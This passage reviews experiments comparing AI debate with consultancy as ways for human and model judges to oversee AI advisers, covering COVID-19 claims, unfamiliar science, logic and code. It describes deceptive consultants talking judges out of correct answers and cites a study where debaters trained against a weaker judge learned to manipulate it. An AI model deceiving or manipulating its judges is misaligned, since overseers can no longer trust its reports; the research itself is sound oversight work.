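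To separate these effects, researchers could first measure how well physicists and equally careful people with no physics training answer the questions unaided, then give both groups the same finished transcripts. The most informative questions would be those that physicists also tend to get wrong on their own, because both groups would have room to improve. On these questions, a smaller gap between debate and consultancy among the physicists would suggest that they were better at catching a deceptive consultant.

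## Judges who already hold an opinion

Judges who haven't heard of "The Cool War" have no opinion about why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans. This suits an experiment, because they must get almost everything they believe about the question from the advisers. Real questions differ because judges may already have opinions about them. Someone asked whether cloth masks work as well as surgical ones, for example, has probably worn both and may have argued about them.

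A judge who starts out doubting the true answer can rationally require stronger evidence to accept it. For example, a judge who gives the true answer a 20% chance needs evidence four times as likely to appear if that answer is true as if it is false to reach 50%. Confirmation bias is a separate problem, in which people look for, trust and remember evidence that fits what they already believe.

It is unclear whether a judge's existing opinion distorts the results of debate or consultancy more. In debate, it gives an advantage to the debater whose side the judge already favors. In consultancy, it makes the judge more receptive to consultants who share the opinion and more resistant to those who don't, whether or not they are telling the truth.

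### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment with judges chosen for their views on COVID-19. The researchers screened 650 candidates on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and selected 34 who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who doubted it. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

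Judges first marked a claim true or false and gave their confidence. They then had three rounds with one adviser (consultancy) or two (debate), all played by GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. In debate, judges could question either adviser in every round. In consultancy, they asked questions in the first round, and the consultant answered in the second and gave final evidence in the third. Judges then answered again. Each session took about 11 minutes.

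| Judges | Protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate finished 10 points ahead of consultancy on claims about COVID-19. The abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, as published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reports a lead of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, so the lead on climate claims was presumably about 4 points.

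The same abstract's figures of +15.2% for mainstream judges and +4.7% for sceptical ones are gaps between debate and consultancy, calculated from the judges' final answers, not the amount each group improved. Debate improved both groups by about the same amount, 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5.0 points more accurate.

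Debate ranked first in both groups, but the evidence is strong only for mainstream judges. The approximate 95% confidence interval for debate's lead is 6 to 24 points among mainstream judges and −4 to +14 points among sceptics. For the sceptics, the paper's text reports a non-significant difference (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The caption is probably a mistake, since an ordinary test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.3.

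It is also uncertain whether the gap differs between the groups. The researchers tested this with a statistical model that accounted for repeated judgements by the same person, and got p = 0.13.

### Who believed the deceptive consultants

The difference between the groups came almost entirely from sessions with deceptive consultants. Figures in the paper imply that mainstream judges were right in 86% of sessions with a truthful consultant and sceptics in 82%. With a deceptive consultant, mainstream judges were right in 29% of sessions and sceptics in 47%.

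People who doubt official accounts of the pandemic may also be warier of a chatbot. If so, this is another case of trusting judges doing badly in consultancy, as some of Khan and colleagues' annotators probably did, and has little to do with the judges' beliefs about COVID-19. The judges' first answers fit this explanation, because their general views made little difference to how they answered these particular claims. Before hearing any adviser, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%.

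When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched about 60% of the time. Deceptive consultants talked mainstream judges out of a correct answer in 46 of 76 sessions. These figures don't fit well with the researchers' suggestion that consultants who disagreed with a judge often met resistance.

How firmly a judge held the first answer may matter more than which camp the judge belonged to. The researchers sorted sessions by initial confidence:

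| Initial confidence | Right after debate | Right after consultancy | Protocol gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 76.7% | 56.4% | +20 |
| 40–70% | 66.7% | 56.3% | +10 |
| Above 70% | 70.7% | 63.4% | +7 |

The gap between debate and consultancy shrank as judges' confidence rose, mostly because confident judges did better in consultancy. They were harder to talk out of a right answer. But people are often confident because they know something about the subject, so the table doesn't show whether these judges were stubborn or knowledgeable.

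Judges were also better calibrated after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy.

### Weaker opinions about unfamiliar science

Almost everyone has lived through the pandemic and heard arguments about it. Carro and colleagues instead wanted topics on which people would have only weak opinions, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Domain experts did not check the statements.

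Participants first chose between two general claims, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific claims, such as two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to prefer the false statement, but the link is loose, with general and specific answers matching in only about 67% of cases.

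Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507, none of them chosen for expertise. Each person judged only one question, so nobody could learn from one session to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side, in three turns of at most 100 words. Its instructions required each argument to follow the matching general claim. The researchers feared that without this rule, a model trained to be truthful might defend the false statement by quietly rewording the true one.

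| General belief | Protocol | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Correct | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Mistaken | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistaken | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| All | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement in debate was statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), and the change in consultancy was not (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues conclude from this that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ. Showing a difference requires comparing the protocols directly.

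On final accuracy, debate leads by 8.9 points, and the approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.089 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.576 \times 0.424}{92} + \frac{0.488 \times 0.512}{80}} = 0.089 \pm 0.149.$$

The true gap could therefore be anywhere from −6 to +24 points. Debate looks better when the comparison is of how much each group changed. Debate judges gained 16.3 points and consultancy judges lost 2.5, a difference of nearly 19 points with an interval from about 2 to 36. However, the debate judges started ten points lower, which gave them more room to rise, and their starting accuracy of 41% was probably bad luck.

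Another 232 people read debates before joining panels, and each recorded a verdict alone before any discussion. Together with the original 92, they make 324 debate judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% before reading the debate to 58.6% after. They started close to the consultancy group and finished ten points ahead of it, with an interval from −2 to +22. Ten points is a reasonable estimate of the gap and matches the COVID-19 result, but this experiment alone doesn't establish it.

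The comparison also has design flaws. Consultancy judges questioned their adviser in a live chat, while debate judges read a finished transcript. Average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, which could have affected how carefully people read.

Debate led consultancy by 12 points among judges who began with the correct general belief and by 10 points among those who began with the mistaken one, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. The overall gap is smaller than either because a larger share of the consultancy judges held the correct belief.

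### Right answers kept and wrong answers corrected

Both teams recorded judges' answers before and after each session. The table gives the share of judges who finished with the right answer, separately for those who began right and those who began wrong, calculated from the published percentages. The last row includes the 232 panel members' individual verdicts.

| Judges | Began right: debate | Began right: consultancy | Began wrong: debate | Began wrong: consultancy |
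|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 87% | 64% | 43% | 42% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 83% | 75% | 46% | 49% |
| Unfamiliar science | 84% | 56% | 35% | 41% |

Debate's whole advantage came from judges who were right to begin with. Judges who began wrong were about as likely to correct themselves after hearing one adviser, who lied half the time, as after hearing two advisers debate. The small differences in the last two columns could easily be due to chance.

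The abstract of "AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims" connects the 4.7-point figure with sceptics who had first misjudged a claim, but those sceptics did slightly better in consultancy than in debate. Carro and colleagues emphasise that debate corrected many more judges than it misled, 20.7% against 4.3%. Consultancy corrected almost the same share, 20.0%, but misled 22.5%.

This is probably because a judge who begins wrong has an even chance of meeting a truthful consultant, and in the COVID-19 experiment such consultants persuaded three quarters of the judges who disagreed with them. In a debate, the judge always hears someone defend the truth, but also hears someone ably defend the mistake. Debate protects a judge who begins right, because someone answers the deceptive adviser.

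Debate is therefore better at preserving correct opinions than at changing mistaken ones. In every row of the table, more than half of the judges who began with the wrong answer still had it after a debate. Among Carro and colleagues' judges with a mistaken general belief, 44% chose the right statement after a debate, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Whether the correction carries over

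A debate that changes what someone thinks about a topic should also help them answer related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 other participants, who read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. For example, after reading about American policy on supersonic flight, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

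Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because the final score was nearly the same as in ordinary debates. That argument is weak because the interval around the difference between the two kinds of debate runs from −15 to +13 points, and 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing. The two questions were also different, so one may have been easier. Accuracy among people with a mistaken general belief rose from 31% to 48%, which is consistent with transfer, but there were only 48 of them. Carro and colleagues did not run a matching test of consultancy.

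### Panels of opinionated judges

Pooling the verdicts of Khan and colleagues' annotators nearly eliminated mistakes, since the annotators' errors were mostly unrelated. Pooling is less effective when judges share a mistaken belief, because they tend to make the same mistake.

Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate and, after the fact, put them into 72 groups of three. They then calculated how each group would have voted based on its members' answers before and after the debate. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, as mentioned earlier.

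Most of this rise comes from the debate itself. Individual judges were right about 59% of the time after a debate. If three such judges made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the simple majorities achieved.

The accuracy of a group depended on what most of its members believed. With weighted votes, the best way of pooling, accuracy rose from 72% to 86% in groups where most members held the correct general belief. It rose from 19% to 44% in groups where most held the mistaken belief, so these groups were still wrong more often than right. A supervisor who wants to benefit from several judges would need people who disagree at the outset.

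Discussion after the debate did not noticeably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models, and accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion. Judges' confidence still rose by about five points during the discussion in both experiments.

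None of these panels judged consultancies. They show that pooling can help opinionated judges in debate, but not whether it would change debate's lead.

### Opinions about the adviser

A judge can also have an opinion about the system they are examining. Anyone paid to check a powerful AI system probably assumes that it is usually right. Recchia and colleagues studied this kind of opinion in two experiments by truthfully telling participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always.

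The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, who each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them also read an argument for each option before the conversation, much like a one-round debate. The model's own answer was right on three of every four questions.

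Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and the researchers found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. But people who had read them deferred to the model less and did better on the questions it got wrong. This last comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it matches the protective effect of debate in the other two studies. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

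For the second experiment, the researchers wanted more committed judges, so they hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork. Each answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

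The list didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it, and the experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead anywhere useful. Ten people who did the same research without any AI assistance also scored 73%. That figure is rough because the group was so small, but it provides no evidence that GPT-4's advice added anything to a web search.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after 20 minutes of research. This happened even in the second wave of the experiment, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that participants found support for parts of GPT-4's reasoning and took it as support for the conclusion.

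That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that a quick web search tended to support the wrong answers, so even an unbiased person would have moved toward them. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the same wrong answer to some participants and the right answer to others, then checking whether the same research leads the two groups to different conclusions.

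### When consultancy is too easy to beat

Recchia and colleagues share Kenton and colleagues' concern that a consultant who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

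The COVID-19 results show how much this could matter. Across all judges, accuracy was about 84% with truthful consultants and 37% with deceptive ones. If three quarters of the consultants had been truthful, and judges had reacted to each kind as before, overall accuracy in consultancy would have been

$$0.75 \times 84\% + 0.25 \times 37\% \approx 72\%.$$

That is slightly better than the 70% in debate. The two protocols would perform equally well if about 70% of consultants told the truth. The figure is about 63% for sceptical judges, who were harder to deceive, and about 74% for mainstream judges.

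This calculation probably makes debate look better than it should, because judges who knew that most consultants were truthful would trust them more and be right more often. But if an adviser was nearly always right and lied only when it mattered, consultancy would have excellent average accuracy, and how often the judge caught the lies would matter more to a supervisor than the average. In the COVID-19 experiment, deceptive consultants fooled judges 63% of the time.

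Recchia and colleagues point out that the problem could affect debate too. If a judge knows or can guess which answer the system would give by default, the judge has effectively heard from a consultant before the debate begins. They call this implicit consultancy. Most debate experiments avoid it because they give the judge no indication of which debater the model would agree with.

### Effects on size and sign

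Judges' prior opinions may well change the size of debate's lead over consultancy, although neither study with human judges shows this conclusively. Debate stayed ahead in every belief group compared in either study.

The figures for judges who began right and wrong suggest when a reversal could happen. Let $r$ be the share of questions on which judges start with the right answer, $a$ the protocol gap on those questions, and $b$ the gap on the rest. The overall gap is then

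$$r\,a + (1-r)\,b.$$

For the COVID-19 sceptics, $a$ is about +8 points and $b$ is about −3, so consultancy would overtake debate if they started right on fewer than about 24% of questions. In the experiments on unfamiliar science, $a$ is about +28 and $b$ is about −6, which puts the threshold at about 18%. For mainstream judges, $b$ is slightly positive, so debate stays ahead however often they start right. Each value of $b$ is close enough to zero that it could be due to chance, so there may be no threshold for any of these groups.

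Ordinary disagreement about a controversial subject doesn't come near these levels. The sceptics' initial opinions were right about 61% of the time. To reach these levels, judges would have to be wrong about nearly every question, as they might be on a set built around popular misconceptions. Debate would help least there, because the judges would have few correct opinions for it to protect.

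## Language models in place of human judges

Small samples weaken most comparisons between groups of human judges, and the groups seldom read the same transcripts. Using language models as judges avoids both problems. They cost little per verdict, and they can judge the same question under every protocol because they keep no memory of earlier sessions. Researchers can also choose stronger or weaker models. Khan and colleagues gave people 47 questions in their main experiment but could test model judges on 400. Kenton and colleagues replaced people with models to reduce costs and iterate faster, and ran about five million model calls.

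Several models can also judge the same transcripts, which isolates the effect of the judge. The results may not hold for human judges.

### Stronger and weaker judges

The main model judge in the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues was GPT-4-Turbo. It was right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, compared with 48% when it saw no arguments and 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between those last two scores, and consultancy about 13%.

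Weaker models then judged the same transcripts. Every judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but accuracy clearly rose with the judge's strength only in debate.

This may be partly because the judges all read the same transcripts, in which GPT-4-Turbo had asked the consultant all the questions. A stronger judge could read the answers more carefully but couldn't ask better questions to bring out a decisive passage that the transcript had missed. Skill at questioning may be what separates good judges from poor ones in consultancy, and this design doesn't measure it.

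GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, became much less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. In consultancy, judges became more accurate with more rounds because further questions made dishonest consultants less convincing.

### Position, length and confidence

Model judges sometimes change their verdict when the two answers swap places, a bias that can distort these scores. Khan and colleagues found this most often with GPT-3.5-Turbo, but even GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident. They had each model judge every debate in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%.

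Position bias pulls accuracy towards 50% and narrows the gap between protocols, as careless guessing does. Kenton and colleagues found that the bias was often stronger in debate than in other protocols, so it may hide part of debate's advantage. But judging each question with the answers in both orders made no significant difference to their average accuracy, and they concluded that randomising the order is enough.

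GPT-4-Turbo also favoured longer arguments. Debaters won more often when their instructions asked for 200 or 300 words instead of 100, so Khan and colleagues enforced strict length limits. Model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

GPT-4-Turbo differed most from the human annotators in its confidence. On transcripts where the annotators had been too cautious, it was overconfident, especially in consultancy. Discarding uncertain verdicts had raised the annotators' accuracy in static debates to 94%, but it helped little with GPT-4-Turbo in consultancy because many of the model's most confident verdicts were wrong.

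### When the judge could have answered alone

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these findings extend beyond stories. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks had an article that the judge couldn't see, five were text tasks with nothing hidden, such as mathematics and logic, and one used images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models judged.

Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of text task. The result for images is less clear. Consultancy did significantly worse according to the main text, but an appendix lists this task as an exception. Debate did less well against a harder baseline, in which the judge answered without help.

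| Judge | Article hidden | Text, nothing hidden | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better than answering alone | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

The only gain in the middle column would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four judges. Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from the arguments, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 could not benefit from arguments made by copies of itself.

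A judge can therefore do better in debate than in consultancy and still do worse than it would alone. A consultant, who defends the wrong answer half the time, can talk a judge out of what it already knows, and adding a second debater may only partly correct this. When nothing is hidden from the judge, a positive protocol gap doesn't show that debate is useful.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, and attributed 11 of the errors to the model's faulty reasoning. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw. When Khan and colleagues' annotators judged wrongly, the usual problem was instead a weak case from the honest debater, but those debates were about stories rather than logic.

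Kenton and colleagues suspected that models judge debates poorly because their training mostly rewards answering questions directly. An experiment by Khan and colleagues gives this some support. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to predict the correct answer on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates, and it became about as accurate as Claude 2.1, a stronger judge. Its judging got worse when they trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

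The ranking also changed when the consultant could choose its own answer. Kenton and colleagues compared this protocol, called open consultancy, with a debate in which one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. The consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions about articles hidden from the judge, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were more accurate with consultancy when the article was hidden. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both protocols, while weaker judges did worse in debate. Judges rejected wrong choices much more often in debate, but they also rejected more right ones.

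### Starting from 85%

Newer models start with more knowledge, which makes debate's effect harder to measure. Carro and colleagues gave model judges debates about unfamiliar science, using questions from the same set they used with people. Claude Opus 4.5 again argued both sides. The table shows results for judges given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p-value |
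|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged consultancies as well as debates. Its accuracy in consultancy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). Its accuracy in debate fell by almost the same amount, but that fall was not statistically significant. Its final accuracy was 2.4 points higher in debate, too small a difference to rank the two methods.

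The people in this study began at 41%, partly through bad luck, so their 16-point gain is hard to compare with these results. Measured as a share of the possible gain, debate helped GPT-5.2 more than it helped people. GPT-5.2 gained 5.5 of a possible 15 points, or about 37%, while people gained about 28% of the points available to them.

A high starting score also leaves more to lose. Suppose a judge with accuracy $p$ reads a debate and then switches its answer at random in a fraction $e$ of cases. Its new accuracy is

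$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p + e(1-2p).$$

Random switching lowers accuracy when $p$ is above 50% and raises it when $p$ is below. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, as it would have if the model had switched at random on about 9% of questions. The same amount of random switching would have raised the human judges' accuracy by between one and two points. It can't explain their whole improvement, because they changed only about a quarter of their answers and would have had to change about 94% at random to reach 58%.

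Carro and colleagues also tried to make the model judges start with the same mistakes as people. They instructed half the judges to hold the correct general belief about a topic and half the mistaken one. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the following results.

| Assigned belief | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
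| Mistaken | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

As with human judges, debate had the advantage overall because most judges started with the correct belief. Judges who started with the correct belief were 18 points more accurate at the end with debate than with consultancy, while those who started with the mistaken one were 13 points less accurate. Consultancy would overtake debate if fewer than about 41% of judges started with the correct belief. That threshold is much closer to an ordinary mix of opinions than the thresholds for human judges, which were around 20% where they existed.

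However, the models may only have been following instructions. The prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these demands conflict. Other models responded differently when assigned beliefs. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and barely changed GPT-5.2.

Adding more model judges didn't help much. Expanding panels from three to seven members didn't significantly improve accuracy, and copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate after discussing a debate. Panels of seven different models improved from 58% to 64% accuracy during discussion, but the judges on these panels also had different demographic profiles, so the mix of models may not have been the only cause.

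### Judges who check the critic

Elasky and colleagues give the most specific account of what makes a model judge benefit from debate. Their May 2026 study compared debate with open consultancy on programming and logic problems. In open consultancy, the model that solved a problem defended its own answer. Debate added a critic that could agree or disagree with that answer, so neither protocol required a model to argue for an answer it would have rejected.

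The researchers measured macro-F1 because accuracy can be high even for a judge that approves every solution. If 74% of solutions are correct, such a judge is 74% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 43% because it never identifies a wrong solution. The table shows how much debate raised macro-F1. It also shows, for the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

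| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

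Debate helped the judges in the first three rows mainly by stopping them from approving bad answers. In the last two rows, the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Those were also the only pairings in which the critic had no clear advantage over the judge, so the five pairings can't show whether the critic's skill or the judge's checking matters more.

A judge's ability to solve the problems did not reliably predict how much it gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic problems alone but gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. However, the logic problems were much harder, and among the three judges of the programming problems, only the best solver benefited from debate.

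The judge's instructions also mattered. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy for Qwen3.5-35B fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, mostly because the model judged better in consultancy. Adding a second, independent consultant to match the compute used in debate did not close the gap in the two pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested.

These gains seem to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that open consultancy matched or beat debate. One likely reason is that the critic could agree with an answer. Such a critic is less likely to give the judge reasons to reject a good answer than an opponent who must attack every answer. This explanation is untested because the models, tasks and measures also differed.

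### Models as stand-ins for people

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested the idea of a stand-in directly. For each person who judged claims about COVID-19, the researchers gave GPT-4o a persona with the same age, education, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports these accuracies after debate:

| Judge | Right after debate |
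|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with persona, unknown to debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with persona, known to debaters | 78.5% |

Debate beat consultancy with every kind of judge, by as much as 19 points with Qwen2.5-7B. The personas were eight points more accurate than the people they imitated. The researchers take this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced systems, but it also means the personas did not imitate those people very well.

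The figures for individual claims show the same pattern. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human verdict in 67.9% of debates. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time would agree in 58% of debates if their mistakes were unrelated. With personas, agreement was 66.1%, although GPT-4o's higher accuracy alone should have raised the 58% to about 61%. The personas therefore made GPT-4o more accurate in debate without making its mistakes more like those of human judges. In consultancy, however, the personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

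Model judges also give a misleading estimate of debate's lead over consultancy. On the 47 questions that Khan and colleagues used with people, debate led with both kinds of judge, but by 22 points with GPT-4-Turbo and 10 with the human annotators.

Khan and colleagues found another sign that people and models respond to different arguments. They rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, according to how often model judges preferred them. One version of Claude 2.1 scored 79 and one of GPT-3.5 scored −60, so model judges should prefer Claude in about

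$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-139/400}} \approx 69\%$$

of debates between the two. Yet the annotators' results were almost the same whichever of them argued, and clearly worse than with GPT-4-Turbo, which model judges had rated only 62 points above Claude. This evidence is indirect, because the annotators saw each model argue against a copy of itself and never had to choose between the two.

Model judges are a reasonable way to choose which protocols to test with people, but their scores shouldn't replace those tests. The scores are direct evidence only where a model will be the judge, as when developers use one model to train another. The model being trained can then exploit the judge's biases. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker model judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught them to manipulate the judge.
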